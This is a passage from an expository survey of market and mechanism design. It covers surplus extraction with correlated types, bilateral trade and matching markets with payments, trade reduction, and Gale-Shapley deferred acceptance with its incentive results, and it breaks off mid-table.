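| Reluctant buyer in total | −125 | 115 | 19 |

Every type expects to gain $19, so everyone joins, every worthwhile trade takes place and the budget balances on average. If the types were independent, the same traders would need a subsidy of at least $5, even under a Bayesian mechanism. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for those who have joined, because no trader's report affects his or her own bet, but ex post participation fails, so a trader can end up worse off than by staying out.

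With more types, the designer may need a menu of bets. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante 2003) explains how the menu works. Each type's bet must take exactly that type's rent on average, and it must cost every other type more than the bet meant for them. Such a menu exists unless some type's beliefs about the other traders are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. In that case, any bet that is unattractive to those other types is also unattractive to this one. The bet a trader should choose depends on her beliefs, so choosing it is not a dominant strategy.

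Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out when an auctioneer can use correlation in bidders' information to earn as much as if she knew every bidder's value. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, gave a condition under which a designer can make rents arbitrarily small in a larger class of problems, and showed that efficient bargaining between two people is possible under conditions on the distributions. They described the inefficiency caused by rents as an artifact of assuming independence. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough to remove virtually all rents.

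### What the bets demand of traders

The bets must grow as the correlation weakens, and no bet works if types are independent. If an eager trader meets an eager one 51 percent of the time instead of 60, and a reluctant trader meets an eager one 49 percent of the time, the buyer must either pay about $1,040 or receive about $1,000.

Large bets make participation sensitive to beliefs. In the original example, a reluctant buyer who thinks half of sellers are eager, when the true figure for her is 40 percent, expects to lose $5 and stays away. With the weaker correlation, an error of one percentage point is enough to keep her out.

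The bets also work only if traders don't mind risk and can pay what they owe. A reluctant buyer loses $125 with probability 40 percent and gains $115 otherwise. She would refuse the bet if she had $300 in wealth and logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion. A buyer with $100 in cash could not pay the $145 she owes when the seller is eager. Amarante credits Jacques Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.

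*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) notes that critics attribute the surplus extraction result to the assumptions of risk neutrality and of a designer and bidders who all know the distribution exactly. *Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (2021) points out that if some bidders instead form mistaken beliefs from past data, the designer would have to know exactly how they do so. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) finds that extraction can still be possible under some uncertainty about beliefs, but that where it fails, the designer may have to offer everyone the same contract.

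The size of the bets cannot fully explain why sellers don't use these auctions. Jacques Crémer told Amarante that he would not use one himself, and that the usual explanation, very high payments under weak correlation, was not good enough because correlation is often strong and sellers still choose ordinary auctions. McAfee and Reny, as Amarante quotes them, took their own result as a reason to doubt that standard mechanism design theory describes well how real institutions are designed. A more modest conclusion is that when types are correlated, the second best for independent types is a poor measure of what is possible in theory, though it may still be a reasonable guide to what is practical.

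### A designed market against a simple auction

Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, measured what a market gains by using the correlation among traders' values. They compared an efficient mechanism based on McAfee and Reny's with the buyer's bid double auction (the k-double auction with k = 1). Each trader's value or cost is the sum of a component common to all traders and an individual one, and traders know nothing about the common component until they see their own value or cost.

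Whatever her value, a buyer then thinks she has an even chance of trading. The designed mechanism charges every buyer a fixed fee and lets those who trade buy at the value they reported minus twice the fee, so on average the discount repays the fee. A buyer who pays what she reports would normally underbid, but the designer sets the discount just large enough that she doesn't want to risk losing the trade. Honesty is a dominant strategy for sellers because they can't influence the price they receive. The leftover money goes back to the buyers in fixed equal shares.

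The table gives results for normally distributed individual components, in units of their standard deviation. The last three columns refer to the designed mechanism.

| Traders on each side | First-best gains | Share lost by the auction | Loss to each buyer who doesn't trade | Standard deviation of the budget | Largest possible deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 7.9% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.87 |
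| 4 | 2.90 | 1.6% | 0.40 | 1.03 | 3.90 |
| 8 | 6.08 | 0.26% | 0.32 | 1.40 | 7.98 |
| 16 | 12.46 | 0.06% | 0.27 | 1.96 | 16.20 |

With eight traders on each side, switching to the designed mechanism would raise total gains by only 0.016, while each buyer who fails to trade would lose 0.32. On average, half of the buyers fail to trade, regardless of market size. The loss never shrinks to zero under the normal distribution, but the returned money can cover it under distributions with fatter tails.

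A second difficulty is that the budget may not balance. The largest possible deficit exceeds the total gains at every market size in the table, but it becomes extremely unlikely as the market grows. The typical imbalance falls from 63 percent of the gains with two traders on each side to 16 percent with sixteen.

Finally, the designer must calculate the fee from the traders' beliefs. In the simple auction, buyers also need beliefs to choose their bids, but the rules don't depend on those beliefs, the budget always balances and nobody loses by taking part. In all but the smallest markets, these advantages seem to far outweigh the gains the auction misses.

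### Exact balance when types are correlated

Side bets usually need an outsider to take the other side. The rearrangement of payments that exactly balances a Bayesian mechanism's budget relies on independent types. Babaioff and colleagues report a result by Aviad Rubinstein and Kangning Wang that no exactly balanced Bayesian mechanism can guarantee a fixed share of the first-best gains when types are correlated. It is an open question whether a Bayesian mechanism that may keep a surplus can guarantee such a share.

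Posted prices do even worse and cannot guarantee a fixed share of first-best welfare either. Suppose there are ten kinds of buyer-seller pair. The smallest has a cost of 1 and a value of 9, the next has 10 and 90, and each later kind is ten times larger than the one before. Larger pairs are proportionally rarer, so each kind contributes equally to first-best welfare. A posted price lets only one kind of pair trade, and in the other nine the seller keeps a good worth a ninth of the buyer's value. Welfare is therefore 20 percent of the first best, and it falls towards zero as the number of kinds and the ratio of value to cost grow.

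A take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer achieves full welfare here, because a buyer with a value of 90 knows that the seller's cost is 10 and offers 10. The buyer's offer keeps its welfare guarantee of 63 percent under any correlation. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2023), in *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values*, prove that no exactly balanced mechanism with a dominant strategy for at least one side can guarantee more. They also show that if neither side needs a dominant strategy, rules without lotteries that satisfy ex post participation cannot guarantee more than about 74 percent.

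Dominant-strategy mechanisms can do much better in particular cases if they use lotteries and let the broker keep a surplus. Babaioff and colleagues construct correlated priors under which such a mechanism gives the traders any chosen multiple of their welfare under the best posted price, even after subtracting the broker's income. But these mechanisms cannot guarantee a fixed share of welfare either. If two neighbouring kinds of buyer-seller pair both trade with high probability, the low-cost seller of one and the high-value buyer of the other must trade with even higher probability, or the broker would run a deficit. Across a long enough chain of pairs, the required probability would exceed 1.

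### Values that depend on the other side's information

Bayesian mechanisms can also have an advantage when participants' information is independent, if one participant's information affects another's value. They should then be compared with ex post incentive compatible mechanisms instead of DSIC ones.

Gershkov and colleagues give an example with two bidders for one good. Each receives a signal of 1 or 10 with equal probability, and the good is worth his own signal plus twice his rival's. When the signals differ, the good is worth 21 to the bidder with the low signal and 12 to the other. The first-best allocation gives it to the low-signal bidder, for an average surplus of 150/8. Under that allocation, a bidder would win less often with a high signal than with a low one, even averaging over his rival's signal, so no payments can make him report his signal honestly.

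The best Bayesian mechanism achieves 135/8. It withholds the good when both signals are 1, since the good is then worth only 3. When the signals differ, it gives the good to the low-signal bidder with probability 3/4 and otherwise to the high-signal bidder. When both signals are 10, each bidder wins with probability 1/2. A bidder therefore wins with probability 3/8 on average whatever his signal. Reporting a low signal raises his expected value from the good by 2.25, because he then wins only when the other bidder's signal is 10, so the mechanism charges 2.25 more for a low report.

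However, a bidder's chance of winning against a rival with a signal of 10 falls from 3/4 to 1/2 as his own signal rises, which violates ex post truthfulness. To satisfy it, the low-signal bidder's chance against that rival can be at most 1/2. The best ex post truthful mechanism tosses a coin between the bidders and yields expected welfare of 132/8, which is 88 percent of the first best, compared with 90 percent for the Bayesian mechanism.

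In bilateral trade the difference can be much larger. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* describes a seller with a signal x, uniform on [0, 1], and a buyer with no private information. Suppose the good is worth x + 0.01 to the seller and 10x to the buyer. If x = 0, the good is worthless to the buyer, so ex post participation rules out a trade. Since a seller with a higher value cannot be more likely to sell, trade never occurs. Average welfare is 0.51, about a tenth of the first best, and this share approaches zero as the 10 is replaced by larger numbers.

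At a posted price of 1.01, the seller always accepts, so the buyer learns nothing about x. She expects the good to be worth 5, so she accepts too, and welfare is almost exactly the first best. She regrets it when x is below 0.101, about one time in ten. Always selling at 1.01 satisfies ex post incentive compatibility, because the seller's report changes nothing and the buyer has nothing to report. The entire loss in this example therefore comes from requiring that the buyer never regret taking part.

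Bayesian mechanisms have limits here too. If the good is worth x¹⁰ to the seller and ten times as much to the buyer, both would gain from trade at almost every x. But at a price p, only sellers who value the good at p or less accept. Their values average p/11, so the good is worth 10p/11 to the buyer on average, less than she pays. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* proves that no exactly balanced Bayesian mechanism with interim participation can produce any trade in this case, so welfare is a tenth of the first best. But when values are linear in the signals, some posted price always secures a fixed share of first-best welfare.

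### A random spread for unknown correlation

A broker who suspects correlation but cannot measure it may prefer a mechanism that works under any joint distribution. *Random Double Auction* proposes one for private values between 0 and 1. The broker announces a fee r and secretly draws a spread uniformly between r and 1. If the bid exceeds the ask by more than the spread, the good sells at the midpoint of the bid and ask, and each trader pays half the fee.

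Honesty is a dominant strategy even though the bid affects the price. If the buyer bids b against an ask of a, her expected gain is proportional to

(b − a − r)·(2v − b − a − r).

The sum of the two factors doesn't depend on b, so their product is largest when they are equal, at b = v. Without a fee, this rule trades at the midpoint with probability v − c, which is equivalent to a random posted price.

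The broker's expected profit from each pair is r·(v − c − r)/(1 − r), or zero if the gap is smaller than r. This profit is linear in the gap wherever trade is possible, so the broker can guarantee a profit knowing only the average first-best gains, G. The best fee, r = 1 − √(1 − G), guarantees a profit of (1 − √(1 − G))². No dominant-strategy mechanism with ex post participation guarantees more, and without a lottery the guarantee is zero whenever G is at most 1/2.

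The mechanism maximises the broker's guaranteed profit, not welfare. If G is 0.75, the best fee is 0.5 and the guaranteed profit is 0.25, but the traders' guaranteed gains are only 0.125. With no fee, those gains would be 0.5625.

Unlike the bets, the random spread never makes an honest trader lose money, and the broker can adjust it for a known degree of risk aversion. The traders still have to trust the broker to draw the spread as announced, which is hard for them to check.

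## Matching buyers to sellers with payments

In the double auctions so far, any buyer could trade with any seller. In practice a tenant needs a flat near work, and a driver can pick up only nearby passengers. A matching market with payments adds a graph of the buyer-seller pairs who may trade. Each buyer wants one unit and each seller owns one. A trader's type is still a single number, because a buyer values all the goods she may buy equally. The market may have further limits, such as a cap on the number of trades, as long as cancelling a trade never violates them. The first best is the permitted set of trades with the highest total gains.

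### One report, several trades

Suppose buyer A has a value of 9 and can trade with seller X, whose cost is 1, or seller Y, whose cost is 4. Buyer B can trade only with X. If B reports 3, A should buy from X, for a gain of 8, because serving both buyers would yield only 5 + 2 = 7. If B reports 6, serving both yields 5 + 5 = 10, so B buys from X and A moves to Y, who does not trade when B reports 3.

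B trades with any report above 4, so he pays 4 under VCG payments. That payment equals X's cost of 1 plus the extra cost of 3 from moving A to Y. A also pays 4 and each seller receives 6, so the broker loses 4, while the gains from trade are 10.

However, *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with all other reports fixed, a trader's report decides only whether she trades in the first best, not with whom. Adding 1 to A's value adds 1 to the gains of every set of trades that includes her, so the best of those sets stays the same. A buys from Y at any value above 4 when B reports 6, and from X at any value above 3 when B reports 3. The designer therefore only needs to check that a higher value, or a lower cost, never reduces a trader's chance of trading.

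### Half the gains on any graph

Bei and colleagues show that if types are independent, the second best achieves at least half of the first-best gains from trade on every graph. Half is the best possible guarantee, because a graph can be a single buyer-seller pair, and some pairs lose almost half of the gains.

As in the two-trader case, the proof requires, for every weight λ on the budget surplus, a rule that scores at least half of the first-best gains. The rule starts from the first best and cancels some of its trades at random. For λ = 1, this amounts to drawing an angle φ uniformly between 0 and 90 degrees. The designer divides the share of the buyer's prior above her value by cos φ, and the share of the seller's prior below his cost by sin φ. The larger shares correspond to a lower value for the buyer and a higher cost for the seller. The designer keeps the trade if the first best would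 still choose it with these weaker types and everyone else's reports unchanged.

For a single pair with uniform types, v = 0.8 and c = 0.5, an angle of 45 degrees turns the types into 0.717 and 0.707, and the trade goes ahead. An angle of 30 degrees turns them into 0.769 and 1, and the designer cancels the trade. Buyers with higher values and sellers with lower costs trade more often, so suitable payments can make truthful reporting a best reply. This rule achieves at least 2/π, or about 64 percent, of the first-best gains. For larger λ the designer draws the two divisors from a different distribution, and the guaranteed share falls towards one half but stays above it.

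The same calculation gives the exact worst-case guarantee for any subsidy. An outside contribution of 1 percent of the first-best gains raises the guarantee from 50 to 56.6 percent, 10 percent raises it to 73.5 percent, and 50 percent raises it to 94.9 percent. Guaranteeing full efficiency on every graph takes a subsidy equal to the entire first-best gains. VCG payments never need more, because each trader receives at most the whole gain from her own trade and each trade has two parties, so the traders together receive at most twice the gains. In the example they receive 14 on gains of 10, so the subsidy is 40 percent of the gains. Competition between the two buyers for X and between the two sellers for A reduces it from the 100 percent needed for a lone pair whose types share the same range.

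### From one pair to a whole market

Liu and colleagues also reach one half. They show that any guarantee for the second best that holds for all independent buyer-seller pairs, including guarantees sharper than one half, holds without loss for all matching markets.

The designer can treat each first-best trade as a two-trader market, with limits that depend on the other traders' reports. In the example with B at 6 and X at 1, the first best pairs A with Y whenever Y's cost is below both A's value and 6. The cap on Y's cost is therefore 5 if A's value is 5, and 6 if A's value is 9. The designer can then apply a two-trader rule to the seller types under each cap.

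If the rule for a cap of 6 produced less trade than the rule for a cap of 5, A might get the good less often by reporting a higher value, which would undermine her incentive to report truthfully. Liu and colleagues therefore let each buyer type trade just often enough to meet the target, starting with the cheapest sellers. A higher cap brings a higher target, so it never reduces trade. A's information rent depends on how often lower types trade, and those types face lower caps, so the rent is no larger than in the two-trader problem. The guarantees for the separate pairs can then be added without loss. If a seller's prior is irregular, Liu and colleagues first replace the entire prior with a regular one that has the same highest score and first-best gains at least as large.

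Because of the reduction, a restriction on priors that improves the guarantee for a single pair improves it equally for a whole market. For instance, the guarantee of about 72.5 percent for a pair in which the buyer's hazard rate never falls also holds for matching markets with such buyers, whatever the sellers' priors. The guarantee is exact in both settings. Earlier work on pairs had only placed it between 58 and 74 percent.

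When every trader has at most two possible types, the second best always achieves at least 8/9 of the possible gains from trade, and this bound is exact. One pair that comes close has a buyer whose value is 1 with probability 4 percent and otherwise 0.01, and a seller whose cost is 0 with probability 4 percent and otherwise 0.99. Among 625 such pairs, on average one has a value of 1 and a cost of 0, for a gain of 1. Another 48 have either a value of 1 and a cost of 0.99 or a value of 0.01 and a cost of 0, for total gains of 0.48. The first trade adds 1 to the budget, but making all 48 of the others would take out 1.5. The second best can therefore make only two-thirds of them, and achieves 1.32 of the possible 1.48, or 89.2 percent. If sellers may have three types, the guarantee falls to 27/32, and it approaches 4/5 as the number of seller types grows.

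### Several goods

When a buyer values different goods differently, her type is a list of numbers. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the half guarantee to markets where traders may exchange several goods, provided that each trader's values or costs add up across trades. A buyer's values for different goods may be correlated in any way, but different traders' types must be independent. Limits on trade may apply jointly across goods and traders.

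Nobody knows a general formula for the second best with such types, so the proof works with bounds instead. It assigns a weight to each possible lie and uses these weights to adjust each type's values for the rents that its trades would create. Each set of weights gives an upper bound on the second best, and the lowest of these bounds equals it. It is therefore enough to show that every bound is at least half of the first-best gains.

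For each set of prices, Bergemann and colleagues construct a random walk over a trader's possible types. If the walk starts at the true type and stops at a suitable random time, the average adjusted value at the stopping point equals the true value. Choosing the best trades after the walk yields at least as much, on average, as choosing them from the averages, so the first-best gains cannot exceed the average adjusted gains at the stopping points. The walk may visit some types more often than they occur under the prior, but this excess grows at a limited rate. Pairing long walks by buyers with short walks by sellers keeps the total excess small enough to prove the one-half bound. Independent stopping times would give a much weaker bound when the budget constraint matters a lot.

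This mechanism is Bayesian truthful, satisfies interim participation and balances the budget exactly. It also never pays buyers or charges sellers. Bei and colleagues left open whether this last condition lowers the guarantee, and Bergemann and colleagues show that it does not.

The proven guarantees under dominant strategies are lower. *On Multi-Dimensional Gains from Trade Maximization* (Cai, Goldner and colleagues, 2020) studies one buyer facing n sellers with different goods. With fixed prices, the buyer picks the good that is best for her, which may not be the one with the largest gain from trade. Suppose she values X's good at 10 and Y's at 6, the prices are 5 and 2, and the sellers' costs are 5 and 0. She buys from X, for a gain of 5, although trade with Y would have gained 6. The paper's dominant-strategy mechanism lets the buyer's prices depend on the sellers' reports. Under common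 limits on what she may buy, it never runs a deficit and achieves a share of the second best that shrinks no faster than 1/log n.

When the buyer wants only one good and all values and costs are independent, Bei and colleagues combine their one-half result with a reduction by Cai and colleagues to guarantee a quarter of the first-best gains. Their mechanism has dominant strategies and ex post participation, but its budget balances only on average. A Bayesian mechanism guarantees half in the same market. The true gap may be smaller, since nobody has shown that dominant-strategy mechanisms can't guarantee more than a quarter.

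### Dominant strategies on a graph

When each type is a single number, requiring dominant strategies again loses no welfare if a broker can absorb gains and losses that cancel on average, so the guarantee of one half also holds for dominant-strategy mechanisms. Never running a deficit is harder.

Brustle and colleagues extend take-it-or-leave-it offers to graphs of buyers and sellers. Their seller-offering version replaces each buyer's value with her virtual value and picks the best set of trades. The buyer-offering version uses the sellers' virtual costs instead. Both use threshold payments, which make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, and both balance the budget on average. The better of the two achieves at least half of the second-best gains from trade. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) shows that choosing between them by coin toss achieves exactly 1/e, or 37 percent, of the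 first-best gains in the worst case. For a single buyer and seller, the exact worst case is unknown and may be slightly better than 1/e.

If all types in the two-by-two example are uniform between 0 and 10, both versions let only A and X trade. A pays 6, X receives 4, and the broker keeps 2 of the 8 in gains. The loss persists in large markets. If all types are uniform on [0, 1], only buyers above 2/3 and sellers below 1/3 trade, which yields 8/9 of the possible gains. The broker collects half of the gains from these trades.

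Trade reduction, as in McAfee's rule, does better in large markets because it takes prices from traders it excludes. On a graph, where only some pairs can trade, dropping the least valuable trade overall is not enough, because a pair dropped in one town sets no useful price in another town it cannot trade with. Babaioff, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, group traders into classes whose members can trade with exactly the same people. They prove that their version of trade reduction approaches full efficiency as the number of trades in every active class grows, provided that each class can trade with only a limited number of other classes. The broker never runs a deficit and keeps any surplus. But the rule guarantees no efficiency in a small market, where it may drop every trade.

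Trade reduction also works when a trade needs more than two people. Babaioff and Nisan describe a lemonade industry in which three pickers ask for $3, $6 and $7 per lemon, three squeezers ask for $1, $3 and $6, and three customers offer $12, $11 and $7 per glass. Making two glasses produces gains of $10. VCG payments give each picker $7 and each squeezer $5 but charge each customer only $9, which requires a subsidy of $3 a glass. Trade reduction drops the second glass, charges the remaining customer $11, and pays the picker $6 and the squeezer $3. The gains fall to $8, of which the broker keeps $2. The markets for lemons, squeezing and juice can run separately, as long as they exchange supply and demand curves.

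Paul Dütting, Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen designed modular double auctions, in which one procedure ranks the buyers, another ranks the sellers, and a third pairs them. The designer can then build a limit on which buyers or sellers may trade into that side's ranking. Suppose that, in the order book from two sections ago, with values of 9, 8, 6 and 4 and costs of 1, 3, 5 and 9, the buyers with values 9 and 8 belong to one firm that may buy only one unit. The buyer ranking is then 9, 6, 4, which allows two trades, with gains of 8 and 3. If trade reduction drops the trade with the smaller gain, the buyer with value 9 pays 8, because her colleague would replace her if she bid less. The seller receives 3 and the broker keeps 5.

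The modular approach needs no prior, has dominant strategies and never runs a deficit. As Babaioff and colleagues point out, it handles limits on each side separately but not limits on who may trade with whom, so it does not cover a general graph. Brustle and colleagues describe its guarantee as a constant share of welfare, while Babaioff and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the gains from trade. The difference matters whenever the ranking is only approximate. If the best buyers value the item at 12, the sellers' costs are 9, and the ranking finds buyers who value it at 10, the mechanism keeps 83 percent of the buyers' value but only a third of the gains from trade.

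Dominant-strategy mechanisms that are exactly balanced, meaning no money leaves the traders, come with guarantees for welfare only. Riccardo Colini-Baldeschi and co-authors designed one for double auctions with certain limits on which buyers may trade together. Their *Approximately Efficient Two-Sided Combinatorial Auctions* (2016) covers buyers who want bundles of different goods. Its mechanism, a variant of posted prices offered to traders in turn, secures a constant share of first-best welfare, and honesty is a dominant strategy if each seller owns one good. But a welfare guarantee can hold even if most worthwhile trades fail, and Babaioff and colleagues note that the double auction version does not become efficient in large markets.

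### Good on average and in large markets

Offers do reasonably well on average but stay inefficient in large markets, and trade reduction has the opposite strengths. Babaioff and colleagues wanted a mechanism with the advantages of both. Simply using trade reduction when at least two trades are worthwhile and offers when only one is would give traders a reason to lie.

Suppose two buyers have values of 9 and 6, two sellers have costs of 1 and 5, and any buyer can trade with any seller. Two trades are worthwhile, so trade reduction drops the buyer with value 6. If she reports 4 instead, only one trade looks worthwhile, and the mechanism uses the offers instead. If the other buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 20 and hers is uniform between 0 and 6, their virtual values at the reported values are −2 and 2. In the seller-offering version, she then buys the good for 3.5 and gains 2.5 by lying.

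Babaioff and colleagues allow offers only between the pair that would trade in the first best, here the buyer with value 9 and the seller with cost 1. The seller learns that the other buyer reported 4, so he knows his buyer's value is above 4. He would like to ask 10.5, but the mechanism caps his price at 5, the highest cost at which he would still be in the efficient trade. The buyer accepts. Half the time the buyer makes the offer instead, under similar limits.

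The resulting mechanism achieves at least a quarter of the second best on average. When q trades are worthwhile, it also achieves at least 1 − 1/q of the realised first-best gains in every case. On a graph, the average guarantee is the same, and the guaranteed share in each case is 1 − d/q whenever that is at least one half. Here d is the largest number of classes any trader can deal with, and q is now the smallest number of trades in any active class. With d = 2 and q = 20, the guaranteed share is 90 percent.

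Under the combination, honesty is only a Bayesian best reply, because whoever makes an offer needs correct beliefs. The second best achieves at least half of the first-best gains, so the average guarantee is also at least an eighth of them, well below the 37 percent from offers alone.

| Mechanism on a graph | Honest reporting | Guarantee | Who keeps a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | best on average | 1/2 of first-best gains | nobody, exact balance |
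| Coin toss between offers | dominant | 1/e of first-best gains | broker, who also bears deficits |
| Trade reduction | dominant | nearly all realised gains in large markets | broker |
| Offers combined with trade reduction | best on average | 1/4 of second-best gains, and nearly all realised gains in large markets | broker |

### Lowest clearing prices

A mechanism can also keep the budget exactly balanced by giving only the buyers a dominant strategy. This works even in an assignment market, where each buyer wants one good but may value different goods differently. Prices clear this market when each buyer gets a good she likes best at those prices, or buys nothing because no good is worth its price to her. In addition, no good sells for less than its seller's cost, and no unsold good is priced above its seller's cost.

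Suppose buyer A values seller X's house at 9 and seller Y's at 7, buyer B values them at 8 and 3, and each seller has a cost of 2. The efficient outcome gives Y's house to A and X's to B, for gains of 5 + 6 = 11. The lowest clearing prices are 4 for X's house and 2 for Y's. If X's price fell below 4, A would prefer X's house to Y's, and both buyers would want it.

These are also the buyers' VCG payments. B pays 4 because X bears a cost of 2 and A loses another 2 by settling for Y's house. In general, each lowest price can be traced through a chain of buyers who would otherwise switch, ending at a seller's cost or a buyer who goes without. The price therefore equals what the purchase costs everybody else, which makes honesty a dominant strategy for buyers. Because buyers now report several values, a buyer can change her own partner by lying, but she gains nothing. If A claims that X's house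 is worth 14 to her, she gets it at a price of 7 and gains 2, whereas she would gain 5 by being honest.

Sellers do have a reason to lie. X could ask for up to 8 and still sell, and Y could ask for up to 6. Trading at these prices, the highest that clear the market, would make honesty dominant for the sellers but not for the buyers. Giving both sides their preferred prices would cost the broker 14 − 6 = 8. If X overestimates B's value and asks for 8.5, B buys nothing and the gains fall from 11 to 5.

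With one buyer and one seller, the lowest clearing price is the seller's ask, so the rule becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller, which achieves 75 percent of the first-best gains in the uniform case. With many close substitutes, the highest and lowest clearing prices are closer together, so sellers gain less from exaggerating their costs. If everyone already knows the sellers' costs, as when a council lets its own flats, only the buyers have private information. The lowest clearing prices then achieve all the gains from trade without a subsidy, and truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for buyers.

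## Two-sided matching without payments

In some markets, participants can't use money to compete for a partner. Hospitals that hire newly qualified doctors, for example, usually fix the salary in the job description, so doctors and hospitals choose each other by preference alone. A participant's type is then a ranking of possible partners, which may leave out those who are worse than no partner. There is no budget to balance and no common unit for adding up gains. Ensuring truthful reporting still means accepting either unstable matches or partners whom some participants rank lower.

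### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, called an assignment unstable if a student and a college who are not matched to each other both prefer each other to what they have. Economists call these two a blocking pair, because they can leave their partners and match with each other. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be unmatched.

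Suppose three doctors want jobs at three hospitals with one place each. Hospital Z accepts any doctor, and the others rank as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | X | Z |
| Cleo | Y | Z | X |
| Hospital X | Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Hospital Y | Ana | Cleo | Ben |

Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure always finds a stable matching. Each doctor applies to their first choice. Each hospital tentatively keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices.

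1. Ana applies to X, and Ben and Cleo apply to Y. Y keeps Cleo and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to X, which keeps him and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to Y, which keeps her and rejects Cleo.
4. Cleo applies to Z, and the procedure ends.

Ana works at Y, Ben at X and Cleo at Z. If a doctor prefers another hospital to her own, she has already applied there and been rejected in favor of someone it prefers. Hospitals replace a doctor only with one they prefer, so that hospital still prefers its current doctor to her, and she and the hospital cannot form a blocking pair.

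Gale and Shapley also proved that every proposer gets the best partner they could have in any stable matching. Suppose doctors propose, and consider the first time a hospital rejects a doctor it could have had in some stable matching. It rejects the doctor for a rival it prefers. No hospital that the rival could have in a stable matching has rejected him yet, so he likes this hospital at least as much as any of those. In the stable matching that pairs the hospital with the rejected doctor, the hospital and the rival would therefore prefer each other to their assigned partners, which contradicts stability. The receiving side gets its worst stable matching, because the best stable matching for one side is the worst for the other, a result that Manea's *Matching Theory* (2016) attributes to Donald Knuth in 1976.

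### No stable mechanism makes honesty dominant for everyone

If Cleo and Z leave the market, two stable matchings remain. One gives both doctors their first choices (Ana at X, Ben at Y), and the other gives both hospitals theirs (Ana at Y, Ben at X). A mechanism that is always stable has to pick one of them.

Suppose two hospitals, X and Y, have one post each. Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. Two matchings are stable, one giving both doctors their first choice and the other giving both hospitals theirs. If a stable mechanism picks the doctors' favourite, X gets Ana, but it can get Ben by claiming that he is the only doctor it would accept. The only stable matching for the reported lists is then Ana at Y and Ben at X, so the mechanism has to choose it. Under deferred acceptance with doctors applying, for example, X turns Ana away, she applies to Y, Y drops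 Ben for her, and Ben applies to X. If the mechanism instead picks the hospitals' favourite, Ana can get X by claiming that it is the only hospital she would accept. So no stable mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy for all participants.

Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, first proved this result, in a model where everybody must have a partner and nobody can shorten a list. With two participants on each side, no hospital can gain by lying under deferred acceptance. With three on each side, reordering a list can have the same effect as shortening it. Suppose Cleo ranks X first and Z second, Y ranks Ben above Cleo, and nothing else changes. If everyone reports honestly, X gets Ana. If X claims to prefer Cleo to Ana, it rejects Ana, who takes Ben's place at Y. Ben then applies to X, which accepts him and rejects Cleo.

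Weakening the stability requirement does not help much. Manea reports a 1994 theorem of José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà, who replaced stability with two weaker conditions: nobody ends up with an unacceptable partner, and no other matching is better for someone and worse for no one. In the two-by-two market, these conditions again leave the same two matchings. If the mechanism picks the doctors' favourite and X then lists only Ben, the mechanism must leave Ben at Y, with X and Ana alone, to keep X from gaining. But if Y then lists only Ana, the conditions require matching Ana with Y and Ben with X, so Y gains by lying.

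### Why proposers can be honest

Roth also proved that deferred acceptance makes honesty dominant for the proposing side, and Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved it independently. *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (Dubins and Freedman 1981) calls a doctor who might lie Machiavelli. The order of applications doesn't affect the outcome, so this doctor can wait until all the others have places. If there are as many doctors as hospitals, one hospital is still empty at that point, and the procedure ends as soon as that hospital receives an application.

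Suppose that Machiavelli would get his fifth choice with an honest list but his third with a false one. In the first case, the false list leads him to apply only to some of his top three choices. With an honest list, he applies to his top four choices and is rejected by all of them. Dubins and Freedman show that extra applications can only cause more applications and rejections elsewhere in the market. Every application and rejection that the false list causes therefore also happens under the honest list before his fourth choice rejects him, including the application that fills the empty hospital. The procedure would then have ended before he reached his fifth choice, which is a contradiction.

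A false list might also include hospitals that he likes less than his third choice. The argument above shows that his third choice would reject him if he left those hospitals off. Adding them back cannot undo that rejection, so the longer list fails too.

A group of doctors cannot all gain by lying either, but one of them can lie to help the others without ending up worse off herself. In the three-hospital market, if Cleo applies to Z first, no hospital rejects anyone, so Ana and Ben get their first choices and Cleo still gets Z. The hospitals do worse, and Cleo and Y now form a blocking pair.

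Honesty is a dominant strategy for proposers only if each has one place to fill. Roth (1985) proved that no stable procedure makes honesty dominant for colleges that admit several students. Ehlers and Massó (2007), in *Incomplete Information and Singleton Cores in Matching Markets*, give an example that amounts to the two-by-two market with a second place at X. Hospitals now propose. If X is honest, it makes offers to both doctors, and Y makes one to Ana, who prefers X. Y then turns to Ben, who prefers Y, so X ends up with only Ana. If X hides its second place, it makes an offer only to Ben. Ana then accepts Y's offer, so Y never turns to Ben, and X gets him, the doctor it prefers.

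### Honesty for every utility scale

A designer could require only that honesty be optimal on average, given correct beliefs about the others, as Bayesian mechanisms do in trade. But whether a hospital should gamble on getting its preferred doctor depends on how much it prefers that doctor to another, which a ranking does not show. Researchers therefore often use ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility, which Claude d'Aspremont and Bezalel Peleg introduced in 1988. It requires honest reporting to maximise a participant's expected utility for every utility scale that fits their true ranking, if the others are honest and the prior is right. Equivalently, for every k, no other report may give a higher chance of getting one of the participant's k best outcomes.

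Suppose the doctors propose in a market with two doctors and two hospitals, and X prefers Ben to Ana. Everyone finds everyone on the other side acceptable, and X considers all the others' rankings equally likely. Its chances are:

| X's report | Gets Ben | Gets Ana | Gets nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
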